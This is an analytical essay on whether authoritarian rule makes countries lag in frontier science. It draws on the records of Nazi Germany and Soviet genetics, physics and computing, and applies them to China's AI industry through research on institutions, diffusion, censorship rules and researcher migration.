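# Do authoritarian regimes lag in frontier science, and will China fall behind in AI?

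## The argument and the German and Soviet records

Historians and sociologists have long asked whether authoritarian regimes fall behind in science, and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) now ask the same about China. An authoritarian regime is a government that voters cannot remove and that restricts speech, association and the courts. Frontier science is research that produces new results rather than adopting or improving known ones. A lag is the time between one country reaching a result and another matching it. In AI, a frontier model is one that performs at or near the best level at a given date. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Compute is the chip capacity available for training and running models.

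The argument that China will fall behind has four premises:

1. The historical record, chiefly that of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, shows authoritarian regimes lagging in frontier science.
2. Political control caused the lag.
3. China exercises the same kind of control.
4. AI research is vulnerable to that control.

If all four hold, China will fall behind in AI.

The second premise goes back to scholars who watched the dictatorships of the 1930s. The sociologist Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described four norms on which science rests: scientists judge a claim without regard to who makes it, share their results, answer to their peers for their honesty, and withhold belief until the evidence is in. Merton thought totalitarian rule leaves less room for such work because it centralises control over institutions. Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, added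 a mechanism. He compared research to a team trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. The helpers do best when each can see and react to every piece the others place, whereas a single director would reduce the team to the ability of one mind. He concluded that central direction of research would bring progress "virtually to a standstill". Karl Popper's defence of the open society, where knowledge grows through free criticism, is a related argument, as is Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's later theory of how institutions help or hinder innovation.

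Merton was more careful than many who argue this way today. He granted that science is not confined to democracies, citing the academies that Louis XIV and Peter the Great founded, and asked instead how much a society achieves relative to what its scientists could achieve. A dictatorship might do a great deal of good science and still do less than it could have. This version of the argument is harder to refute but also harder to test, because nobody can observe what those scientists could have achieved.

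"Lagging" also covers three different failures. A country can make fewer discoveries than its rivals, turn discoveries into working technology more slowly, or be slower at diffusion, the spread of technology through an economy. The Soviet Union did far better on discoveries than on the other two, so the relevance of its record to China depends largely on which failure one is predicting.

### Germany after 1933

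Germany entered the twentieth century at the top of world science, and in the 1920s the University of Göttingen still drew foreign physicists such as Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. On 7 April 1933, just over two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law under which it dismissed civil servants with a Jewish grandparent, along with Communists and others it considered politically unreliable. The law covered university staff. Some people with long service or close relatives killed in the First World War kept their posts at first, but the government ended that exemption in 1935. More than 1,000 academics lost their positions. The economist Waldinger (2012), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, counted the losses in three fields at German and Austrian universities between 1933 and 1940:

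| Field | Share of scientists dismissed | Their share of top-journal papers before 1933 | Their share of citations to pre-1933 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 15.0% | 23.8% | 64% |
| Chemistry | 14.1% | 22% | 23.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.7% | 31.0% | 61.3% |

Eleven of those dismissed had won or would win a Nobel Prize, including Albert Einstein, Max Born and Erwin Schrödinger. Most of the purge came at once. According to History News Network's *Unusual Research Finding From Nazi Policies at Universities*, about 18% of Germany's mathematics professors lost their posts in 1933 and 1934 alone, and the careers of highly cited professors' doctoral students suffered most.

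Several things could explain the decline of German science after the war, so Waldinger compared the effects of the dismissals with those of Allied bombing on the same universities. Both affected departments very unevenly. Heidelberg lost 60% of its mathematicians but none of its physicists, and bombs destroyed some science buildings and left others undamaged. Waldinger tracked physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at seven dates from 1926 to 1980 to see how output changed in those that had lost more people or more buildings.

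*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016), the published version of the study, estimated that losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of the ordinary spread in output), and that the effect lasted. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and only temporarily. In the 2012 working paper, the bombed departments had recovered by 1961, while those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980. Over the whole period, the dismissals reduced the affected departments' top-journal papers by about a third, roughly nine times the reduction from bombing. Losing a scientist in the top 5% reduced output several times as much as losing an average one, mainly because departments without top scientists then hired weaker people.

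This is unusually good evidence that a dictatorship wrecked part of its own science, but it supports the second premise only in a narrow form. According to historical studies that Waldinger cites, 87% of the dismissed chemists and 79% of the dismissed mathematicians were Jewish or of Jewish descent. The regime expelled them for their ancestry, regardless of what they had published. It also tried to control ideas. Merton noted the physicist Johannes Stark's contrast between a realistic "Aryan" science and a dogmatic "non-Aryan" one. But a comparison between departments can't detect the effect of a doctrine that the state pressed on all of them equally, so Waldinger's figures don't measure the harm it did. They show the damage from expelling people, and it would take a further argument to extend that finding to a government that censors its scientists but keeps them and pays them well.

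A state that spends heavily on one weapon can still lead the world in it while its universities decline. Under the Nazi regime, German engineers built the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, and no other country had a match for it when the war ended. The historian Holloway (2019), in *Science, Technology, and Modernity*, lists captured technology and German specialists among the sources of the Soviet Union's post-war weapons programmes.

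### Four Soviet fields

The Soviet Union is the better test of how government control of ideas affects science, because the Communist Party interfered with the content of science for decades. Around 1930 the party took over the Academy of Sciences, imposed censorship, ended nearly all travel abroad and assigned party philosophers to look for ideological deviations. According to Holloway, the Soviet Union may also have spent a larger share of national income on research and development in the 1930s than any other country. Some scientific fields fared much better than others under the regime.

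Genetics fared worst. Collectivisation had thrown farming into crisis, and millions died in the famine of the early 1930s. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko offered simple methods for raising yields, claimed that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during life, and attacked genetics in the language of Stalinist politics. Holloway thinks the farm crisis explains Lysenko's rise better than ideology does. The geneticists' hybrid varieties required the state to deliver fresh seed to collective farms every year, which it could not manage in a chaotic countryside. Lysenko's methods needed no such deliveries and implied no criticism of collectivisation, and officials barely checked whether they worked. In 1940 the state arrested his main opponent, Nikolai Vavilov, who died in prison. In August 1948 Stalin edited Lysenko's attack on genetics and let him announce that the party's Central Committee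 had approved it. Teaching and research in genetics largely stopped, and Lysenko kept some of his power until 1964.

Soviet physicists nearly suffered the same fate as the geneticists. Within months of Lysenko's triumph, a committee was preparing a conference on physics teaching, with a draft resolution against "groveling before the West". The Soviet Union had not yet tested an atomic bomb, which it first did in 1949, and the conference never opened, apparently because leading physicists in the atomic project warned its head, Lavrentii Beria, that the meeting would interfere with their work. Holloway calls this explanation plausible but says no document proves it, though nuclear scientists did write to Beria in 1952 to complain about an attack on quantum mechanics.

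Historians disagree about why physics escaped. *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War* (Gerovitch, 2001) describes three explanations. Nikolai Krementsov credits the value of physics in the Cold War, Alexei Kojevnikov credits the physicists' skill or luck at Stalinist politics, and Paul Josephson stresses how arbitrary the whole system was. Usefulness alone cannot explain this, since Stalin needed grain as well as bombs. How quickly a mistake shows also seems to matter. A bomb built on bad physics fails on the test range in front of the people who ordered it, whereas a bad farming method can go unnoticed for years when harvests are poor and reports are unreliable.

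The Soviet attitude to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, went from hostile to enthusiastic in about a decade. Soviet journalists and philosophers began attacking the field in 1950, and libraries withdrew its founding book, by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, as Gerovitch recounts in Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015). In 1955 three leading figures in military computing defended cybernetics in a journal that had condemned it. By 1961 the party had named it in its programme as crucial to building communism.

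Scholars disagree about how much harm the campaign did. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, called the story that Stalin suppressed computing and cybernetics "something of a myth". The Soviet Union did build computers, mostly for the military. Gerovitch found a less visible harm. To avoid becoming targets of the campaign, computer specialists presented their machines as giant calculators, replaced suspect words such as "information" and "memory", and played down uses in biology, economics and sociology.

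When the Soviet Union later embraced computing, it had trouble spreading the technology. Party leaders rejected plans for a nationwide computer network in the 1960s and 1970s. Each industrial ministry instead built its own incompatible information system and used it to protect its power. According to Nautilus, the number of documents circulating in the Soviet economy rose from roughly 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion in the mid-1980s.

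The lag is easiest to measure in computing. Soviet engineers started close behind the leaders. In 1951 a small group in Kiev finished the MESM, continental Europe's first stored-program computer (one that keeps its instructions in memory, as modern machines do), two years after the British EDSAC. Mikhail Lavrent'ev, who directed the main computer institute in Moscow, had told his staff in 1950 that they were 10 to 15 years behind the Americans. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the MESM's date, and he gave it while urging them to catch up.

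The gap then widened. The Ural-10 family of computers went into production in 1965, and Goodman judged its real counterpart to be an IBM series that had appeared in quantity in 1960–61, four or five years earlier. In *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), the CIA estimated that the Soviet bloc was about seven years behind in general-purpose computers by the mid-1970s. The agency expected the bloc's machines of the late 1980s to be comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a lag of some fifteen years.

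The gap in production was larger still. Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of their most important model and its transistorised successor over about fifteen years. IBM built more than 14,000 computers in its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963, and more than 35,000 in its System/360 family by 1970.

Ideology explains only part of this. The armed forces took nearly all the early computer time. A commission at the Academy's computing centre recommended leaving at least 20% of the hours for unclassified science, but its members were all defence researchers, and they often divided the time among themselves. Secrecy also kept Soviet teams apart. According to Gerovitch, one engineer complained in 1955 of knowing more about foreign research than about a rival Soviet bureau's work. Goodman puts more weight on demand. The Soviet Union had no business-equipment industry and no salesmen, while in the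 United States customers often inspired technical advances.

In the late 1960s Soviet leaders chose to copy IBM's System/360, which was a proven success and came with a huge stock of software. They developed the resulting Ryad computers with their East European allies. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) traces the decision to a 1967 resolution that made foreign computers part of the national plan, and argues that Western export controls and Soviet policy together widened the gap with the West. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister, later said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one".

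Sulim may judge the decision to copy too harshly. The Ryad machines gave ordinary Soviet users disk storage and decent printers for the first time, and the CIA's analysts thought that copying had removed many risks. But copying also made a lag part of the plan, because a country that copies waits for a rival's product to prove itself before starting its own version.

### What historians make of the Soviet record

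Loren Graham, a leading American historian of Soviet science, asked whether freedom or money matters more to research and concluded that "the support counted for more than the repression", as quoted in MIT Technology Review. The Soviet Union persecuted scientists atrociously, but it also funded science more generously, relative to its means, than any other country in history. Kojevnikov's *Stalin's Great Science* examines the same puzzle in physics. According to the University of Georgia's summary, *Book explores science under Stalin*, world-class work grew up amid political violence, isolation and censorship, and it depended on a special relationship between experts and politicians that later eroded.

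Holloway agrees that Soviet science flourished, and says the failure was in technology, where the country was falling behind in the 1970s and 1980s. The success of Soviet science is strong evidence against Polanyi's prediction of a standstill. Polanyi could partly reply that even in the worst years Soviet scientists went on reading foreign journals, so they could still follow most of the work being done elsewhere.

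Holloway also writes that Soviet officials distrusted their own scientists and tended to withhold support from a new idea until someone could show that the West was working on something similar. This did hurt original work, and it is probably the best evidence in the Soviet record for the second premise as it applies to discovery. Waiting for a Western precedent makes sense when a country is catching up, but it makes it harder to discover anything first.

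Russia's weakness in turning ideas into products is older than the Soviet Union. Graham's main example in *Why Does Russia Have So Much Trouble Modernizing?* is the laser. Two Soviet physicists, Alexander Prokhorov and Nikolai Basov, shared the Nobel Prize for it with the American Charles Townes, yet decades later Russia had only 1% to 1.5% of the world laser market. Russia had the same problem with railways under the tsars. It opened its first steam line in 1837, five years after France, but by 1855 it had 653 miles of track, compared with 17,398 in the United States. Graham blames courts that answer to the government, weak property rights, corruption, contempt for business, and the separation of teaching from research. Communism cannot have caused a pattern that began before it. Autocracy might have, since the tsars were autocrats too, but contempt for business is a separate cause that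 another authoritarian country need not share.

### From two cases to a rule

People cite Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union in this debate because both failed. Choosing cases by their outcome is a poor way to find a cause, since the two countries shared much besides authoritarian rule, including enormous losses in the Second World War. The Soviet Union also had central planning, which Holloway counts as a separate obstacle to innovation. A one-party state can abandon central planning without becoming a democracy. Cross-country statistics have the advantage that they can provide a fairer sample, one that includes authoritarian states that did well and democracies that did badly.

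Imperial Germany is a partial counterexample to the argument. Before 1914 the emperor appointed the chancellor and the elected parliament could not remove the government, yet German scientists stood, in Waldinger's words, "at the pinnacle of their profession". The empire fits the definition of an authoritarian regime only in part, because its courts had real independence and its professors had wide freedom in what they taught and studied. Its record therefore shows that a country can lead world science without democracy, but not whether it can do so while policing its universities. Scientists on the Soviet bomb project also had some freedom in their work. Holloway has described the project's closed laboratories as "islands of intellectual autonomy", where political controls were looser and scientists could exchange ideas freely. Both cases suggest that the freedom that matters most to research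 may be scientists' freedom at work, which a dictator can grant or withdraw field by field.

AI in China most resembles computing among the four Soviet fields. Gerovitch treats computing as a borderline case between physics, which the state needed for weapons, and biology, which it judged by ideology. The Chinese government likewise wants AI for economic and military strength but worries about what chatbots might tell people about politics. In both cases, the United States led the field and restricted hardware exports, and much of the technology's value comes from its widespread use.

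Chinese AI does not share several of the problems that most harmed Soviet computing. Chinese AI companies compete for customers, while Soviet computer factories had little risk of losing theirs. Chinese researchers read and publish in the same literature as their American rivals, and several Chinese firms release open-weight models that foreigners can inspect and build on, whereas a Soviet ministry tried to keep its computers out of the newspapers. AI also resembles the bomb in that tests reveal failure whatever the makers report to their superiors, and a coding or mathematics test can do so within hours. The comparison with Soviet computing is strongest for chips, which China must either buy within the limits of export rules or make itself.

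## The case that one-party rule will hold Chinese AI back

The economists who make the best case that one-party rule will hold back Chinese AI accept that China has done things the Soviet Union never did, such as letting private firms compete. But they expect a government that fears losing power to restrain the people who produce new ideas, however much it wants the growth those ideas bring.

### Why rulers might fear innovation

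Acemoglu and Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics with Simon Johnson, distinguish inclusive institutions from extractive ones. Inclusive institutions protect property and open opportunities to much of society, while extractive institutions concentrate power and gains in a small group.

Extractive rulers usually want growth, because a richer country gives them more to take. But when growth depends on innovation, new technology ruins old businesses and enriches new people, who may use their money and organisation to challenge the rulers. Acemoglu and Robinson (2002), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, called this the "political replacement effect". Rulers can tax the proceeds of innovation only while they hold power, so blocking the technology can be the safer choice for them even if it makes everyone poorer.

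Catch-up growth carries less of this risk. A poor country can grow for decades by moving farmers into factories and buying machines invented elsewhere. Countries at the frontier have no proven model to copy and can't know in advance whose position the next idea will upset. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Acemoglu and Robinson attributed China's growth to existing technologies and rapid investment, "not creative destruction", and expected that growth to fade.

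Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson draw their statistical evidence from former European colonies. Rich countries tend to have better institutions, but wealth might produce the institutions. To address this, they used the death rates that early settlers faced from local diseases, which should affect a modern economy only through its institutions. Where settlers survived, they came in large numbers and resisted harsh rule, and the institutions they won tended to last. Using this method, Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, attributes perhaps as much as 51% of the variation in income among these countries to institutions, and finds that extractive institutions go with less advanced technology. Mainland China is not in the sample, so the results apply to it only by analogy.

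People who apply the theory to China seldom mention that, in the 2002 model, rulers are unlikely to block innovation if they face strong political competition or are so entrenched that innovation can't unseat them. Rulers block it when they face little competition but still feel insecure, and foreign threats make them less likely to do so. Acemoglu and Robinson used the model to explain why Germany industrialised in the nineteenth century while landed aristocrats in Russia and Austria-Hungary held industry back. The Chinese Communist Party has no organised opposition and sees the United States as a dangerous rival, so on this model it should promote AI, unless AI companies come to look like a threat.

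Acemoglu has been more pessimistic about China than the model requires. Writing for Project Syndicate in October 2022, he argued that no non-democratic regime had ever sustained innovation-based growth, and that Chinese AI lagged behind the American leaders in the field. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model competitive with American ones, and Nvidia's share price plunged.

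Acemoglu replied in the Taipei Times the next month. He admitted a "bias" towards thinking that top-down control hampers innovation and granted that DeepSeek appeared to challenge that view. But he attributed its success to skilled engineering with methods Americans had pioneered, including the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). He also thought one company's success proved little, especially when the company had grown out of a hedge fund and perhaps escaped the state's notice. He wondered whether it would stay creative once officials were watching.

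The point about a single company has not held up well. DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, well after it became famous. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) report in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that many American start-ups now build on models from two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and Alibaba. Acemoglu's other question, whether Chinese researchers will produce game-changing techniques of their own, is a better test of the theory, because the theory allows for catching up quickly.

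### Borrowed openness

Yasheng Huang, an economist at MIT, thinks China innovated because its entrepreneurs and scientists could use other countries' institutions. His example in the Taipei Times (2023) is the computer maker Lenovo, which started in 1984 with money from the Chinese Academy of Sciences but raised much of its early capital in Hong Kong. It made Hong Kong its legal home in 1993 and listed its shares there in 1994. Nine of the world's twenty largest technology companies in 2018 were Chinese, and six of those had legal homes in Hong Kong or other territories outside the mainland. Huang concludes that China "outsourced" the rule of law to Hong Kong, then damaged it there with the 2020 national security law.

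Chinese scientists also drew on freedom abroad. In The China Project's *The Rise and Fall of the EAST*, an interview about his book of that name (the letters stand for exams, autocracy, stability and technology), Huang points out that China sent students to the United States before the two countries had restored diplomatic relations. A Chinese scientist who moved to MIT got its academic freedom as well as its training. Huang argues more broadly that a country needs both "scale", meaning uniformity and state support, and "scope", meaning variety of people and ideas. He dates the end of China's good balance between the two to 2018, when Xi Jinping abolished presidential term limits, and doubts that state support alone can keep up the old rate of success. When his interviewer suggested that China might already have passed a critical mass, Huang answered that he could not see how that would work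 for semiconductors, which depend on collaboration between countries.

DeepSeek supports only part of this account. Its founder's hedge fund paid for it, so it didn't need Hong Kong's stock market or foreign investors. In *China's innovation paradox*, Magnus (2025) quotes the founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that "our problem has never been funding" and that the problem is the embargo on advanced chips. The embargo fits Huang's warning about lost access, but it is an American policy and would probably hurt a democratic China too.

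Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, is more concerned with the concentration of decisions inside China. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, Frey (2025) argues that breakthroughs come from many people trying different things, while central coordination works best for refining what already exists. He argues that in China, licences, credit and contracts now go to politically reliable conglomerates, provinces experiment less, and officials chase crude targets such as patent counts. Firms without strong connections, like DeepSeek, tend to be the most innovative and have the least protection. His historical examples include Japan, France and Italy, democracies whose coordinated economies caught up well and then struggled in the computer age. He also warns about concentration in the American AI industry. His argument is therefore against centralisation, which one-party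 rule makes easier but which also occurs in democracies.

The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang rejects the theory behind much of this. In *The 2024 Nobel Laureates are not only wrong about China* (The Ideas Letter, 2024), she argues that Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson misread the West as well. When the American economy took off, its institutions were inclusive for elite white men and extractive for nearly everyone else, including enslaved Africans, Native Americans and Chinese railway workers. Industrialists praised free markets while profiting from state favours. Ang also thinks the colonial data show only that rich countries tend to be liberal democracies. That is too harsh, since the data on settler death rates were meant to test whether institutions cause growth. But she cites a better objection from the economist Edward Glaeser and colleagues, who argue that settlers brought skills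 and education as well as institutions, and that the data can't separate their effects.

Ang finds luck and room to catch up an unsatisfying explanation for China's three decades of growth, since other poor countries had the same room and did not use it. She credits the growth to the competition, accountability and partial limits on power that Deng Xiaoping introduced within a one-party state. Beijing set directions, and local governments and entrepreneurs adapted them, a combination she calls "directed improvisation". If she is right, authoritarian regimes differ too much for the German and Soviet cases to settle what China will do. Yet she writes that Deng's limits proved fragile and that Xi has steadily reversed them since 2012. She objects to the theory but largely shares Huang's and Frey's worry about China's recent direction.

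### Demand and diffusion

A country could also invent good AI and fail to use it. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, Guo and Xu (2026) argue that an industrial revolution needs a long series of inventions that build on one another, and customers who want them. They say the inventions come from free institutions, through independent courts, private investors and open debate, and that much of the demand comes from high wages, which make automation worth paying for. In their view, China lacks these institutions because the party controls courts, banks and universities, while weak household income, overcapacity and falling prices leave companies little reason to automate.

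Guo and Xu exaggerate when they claim that no industrial revolution has ever begun outside advanced democratic capitalism. Only a small minority of British adults could vote when Britain industrialised, and imperial Germany was a leader of the second industrial revolution. Their account of weak demand is also hard to reconcile with the number of robots Chinese factories are installing. According to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap* (2026), a newsletter's summary of Stanford University's AI Index, China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, though subsidies may explain some of that.

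Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a separate argument that would apply even if China succeeds at inventing. He thinks national strength comes mainly from spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that have uses in almost every industry. He says the United States overtook Britain by adopting machine tools across its factories rather than by leading in the most important inventions. He offers the Soviet Union as a warning, since one comparison of nine technologies ranked it best at pioneering innovations and worst at adopting them.

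Ding sees a milder form of the same gap in China. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), he noted that China ranked 83rd on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. He also counted 29 universities in China, compared with 159 in the United States, that employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference, a rough sign of where ordinary AI engineers could get decent training. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he adds that American firms' cloud adoption rate in 2018 was more than double that of Chinese firms. Part of the reason is political, because censorship and rules on storing data inside China made it hard for small businesses to access foreign cloud services.

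Most of these figures predate the present AI boom, and newer ones conflict. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from a Washington think tank, compares three estimates, by the software company SAS with Coleman Parkes Research, by the consultancy McKinsey, and by Microsoft:

| Estimate | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
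| McKinsey, March 2025 | Overall AI use (Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

Microsoft's figure is the most favourable to Ding, but the company estimates use from activity on its own products, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) cautions that coverage is limited in parts of China. The Wire China reports that Chinese apps have fewer users than leading American ones, but these counts exclude people who download open-weight models and run them elsewhere. Manila Bulletin's *The rapid embrace of AI in China* (2026) also points to enthusiasm, describing crowds in Beijing and Shenzhen getting engineers to help them install an AI agent on their laptops.

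Even if China lags in everyday use, authoritarian rule may not be the reason. In Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the United Arab Emirates ranked first, with 70.1% of working-age people using AI, and Qatar ranked tenth. Voters cannot remove the government in either country. The United States ranked 21st, at 31.3%. China was outside the listed top 25, but so were most democracies. Ding's argument is strong on why diffusion matters but weaker as evidence against China's political system. In an early 2026 interview, reposted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026), he still held that a "diffusion marathon" over decades would decide the contest.

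### The crackdown on technology firms

The clearest case of the party acting against China's own innovators began in November 2020, when regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, days after he publicly criticised them. In 2021 they fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion and banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, and in 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion. This looks like the political replacement effect, since the party weakened private companies that had gained money, data and influence.

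In his 2022 article, Acemoglu argued that the crackdown had shifted companies' focus from innovating to pleasing officials, but he gave no figures. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to CIW, though state-backed funds make the real gap smaller. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the crackdown, which coincided with COVID lockdowns, a property collapse and new American restrictions. A test would need to compare the sectors that regulators targeted with similar ones they left alone.

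The record of start-ups gives Acemoglu's claim limited support. Regulators mainly targeted consumer platforms, lending and tutoring, and may have pushed money and engineers towards fields the state favoured, including AI. DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, just after the harshest period of the crackdown. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, so he had alternatives to starting a company in China.

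The government later relented. Magnus says official rhetoric about private firms softened as the economy weakened, and in February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including Ma and Liang. But security and anti-espionage laws still bind companies, and founders have no independent court to protect them from another campaign. Investors who expect to wait ten years for a return have to allow for that risk. The harm is hard to see because part of it is companies that nobody starts.

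A less overt kind of control may also hurt research at Chinese universities. Acemoglu, with Jie Zhou and David Yang, found evidence that Chinese academics choose research topics to please deans and department heads, and that this lowers the quality of their work. This matters less for frontier models, which companies mostly build, than for the basic research that might produce the next AI method.

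### Censorship of language models

A language model can write about anything, which is a problem for a government that censors. In April 2023 Chinese regulators published draft rules that would have made developers responsible for the truth of their training data, which is nearly impossible to ensure for text scraped from the internet. Under the final measures, which took effect that August, developers must instead take effective steps to improve the data's accuracy. Public services must uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that undermines state power or national unity. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exempt research and products not offered to the public in mainland China.

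That exemption reduces the harm to research, because a laboratory can train and test a model freely and censor it before release. The rules clearly affect political answers. Magnus points out that DeepSeek's model repeats the government's line on Xi, Taiwan, Tibet and the Tiananmen massacre. It is less clear whether the rules also make models worse at mathematics or programming. Guo and Xu think they do some harm, because censorship and bureaucratic secrecy reduce the quality of Chinese data and make it harder to share. But Chinese developers also train on foreign text and code.

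One experiment suggests that developers can add or remove censorship without much effect on a model's other abilities. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that Beijing censors, and reported that its mathematics and reasoning scores held up. R1 may still have lost some ability because of data that DeepSeek left out of the original training. But the AI Index found Chinese and American models converging on capability measures by 2026, so any such loss must be small or offset by something else. The censorship rules more plausibly slow the adoption of Chinese AI, since every public product needs checks and some foreign customers will not trust a censored model.

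### Where the researchers go

Many of China's best AI researchers have left by choice, unlike the scientists Germany expelled in 1933, whose loss damaged German science. When Meta announced its superintelligence laboratory in June 2025, it named 11 recruits. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that seven of them were born in China.

Most researchers who leave China stay away. Sheehan and Zhuang looked at 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, and found 100 who had earned their first degrees in China and were working at American institutions that year. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Though few, the ten are important, because they include Yang and several others who now lead companies or laboratories.

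This sample excludes people who never went to the United States, and their share appears to be growing. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, Chinese institutions' share of these top researchers rose from 11% to 28%, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%.

DeepSeek shows that a company can reach the front rank with a staff that mostly never trained abroad. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, writing for the Hoover Institution (2026), traced the 356 people who wrote its seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145, or 53.5%, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China, but that is weak evidence about Chinese researchers in general, because people who write papers for a Chinese company are likely to live in China. Foreign experience still helped, as the 80 researchers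 who had held an American affiliation were the most cited group.

None of these counts records why people moved. Salaries, families and access to chips matter as well as politics, and American policy can both attract and deter them. From 2018 Chinese students faced visa delays and talk of an outright ban. Prosecutors also brought espionage-related cases against Chinese researchers, and many of those cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Sheehan and Zhuang think the United States will need research grants and reliable visas to keep attracting people. A fall in arrivals from China may therefore be due to American policy as much as to any improvement in conditions in China.

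The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had also begun advising leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Such limits may keep staff and secrets at home in the short run, but they cut researchers off from the foreign laboratories and colleagues that, according to Huang, made Chinese science productive. They also give talented students who want to travel freely a reason to leave before they become important enough to restrict.

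## The case that autocracies can reach the frontier

Acemoglu and Robinson accept that foreign threats make rulers less likely to block new technology. Mark Zachary Taylor, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, puts such threats at the centre of his theory. In *The Politics of Innovation* (2016), he argues that countries are more innovative when their external threats outweigh their domestic conflicts. In his view, this balance matters more than domestic institutions, including democracy, which do not determine how innovative a country is.

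### External threats

New technology shifts wealth and power, and the people who stand to lose often use politics to slow it down. A country that fears attack, or that has to import its food and fuel, has strong reasons to override them. Innovation helps it make its own weapons and earn the foreign currency it needs for imports. Taylor calls this theory "creative insecurity".

Taylor (2018), in *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?*, listed 20 countries that had been strong democracies for at least thirty years by 2014 without becoming top innovators. Some, such as India, were poor, but Australia, Italy and Norway were rich. The countries he classed as rapid innovators between 1970 and 2012 were Finland, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore and South Korea. Taiwan and South Korea were dictatorships until the late 1980s, and one party has governed Singapore since 1959.

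Taylor scored 34 countries on the balance between foreign and domestic dangers, using signs such as strikes, inequality, past wars and dependence on imported food and energy. Regime type plays some part in his scores, because he counts a military dictatorship that defends the status quo as a sign of domestic tension.

China is not among the 34, so any prediction about it is an inference. It imports most of its oil and faces the United States military over Taiwan, which should push it to innovate. It also has high inequality and a ruling party that worries constantly about unrest, which should weaken that push. The foreign threat has grown since Washington began restricting chip exports, so the theory implies that China should now be trying harder in AI and semiconductors, partly because of American policy.

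Taylor thinks countries need foreign contacts as well as a reason to innovate, because people pass on much technical skill in person. These contacts include study abroad, factory visits and foreign investment. Taiwan, South Korea and Israel got protection, university places and customers from the United States. China's main threat is the United States, the country it learned most from, so the rivalry that gives China a reason to innovate also cuts its contacts. The Soviet Union was in a similar position, and its computers were poor even though its weapons were excellent.

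### What the cross-country statistics show

Democracies produce more patents than autocracies, but they also tend to be richer, so economists have tried to isolate the effect of the political system. Gao, Zang and colleagues found in *Does democracy cause innovation?* (2017) that becoming democratic does not by itself raise patenting. Wang, Feng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *The impacts of democracy on innovation* (2021). Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues studied freedom in universities instead of democracy in *Academic freedom and innovation* (2024).

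| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 156 countries, 1964–2010 | Difference-in-differences, which compares changes in countries that democratised with changes in countries that did not | No direct positive effect on the number, citations or originality of patents |
| Wang and colleagues | 132 countries, 1980–2017 | Panel GMM, which typically uses countries' earlier values to separate cause from effect | Democracy promotes innovation, measured by patent and trademark applications |
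| Audretsch and colleagues | 157 countries, 1900–2015 | Regression that allows for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide trends | One standard deviation more academic freedom goes with 41% more patent applications and 29% more citations |

Part of the disagreement over democracy may come from what the researchers counted. A company can register a trademark for a new soft drink without doing any research.

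In *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation*, Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024) tried to explain the mixed results. They found that democracy affects innovation indirectly, mainly by improving how a society processes information and much less by producing pro-market institutions. They warn that democratising states often free their markets without lifting censorship. China has also freed many of its markets while keeping censorship, so this finding counts against it. But if access to information is what matters, an authoritarian government can give scientists more of it than it gives everyone else, as Stalin did with his bomb physicists.

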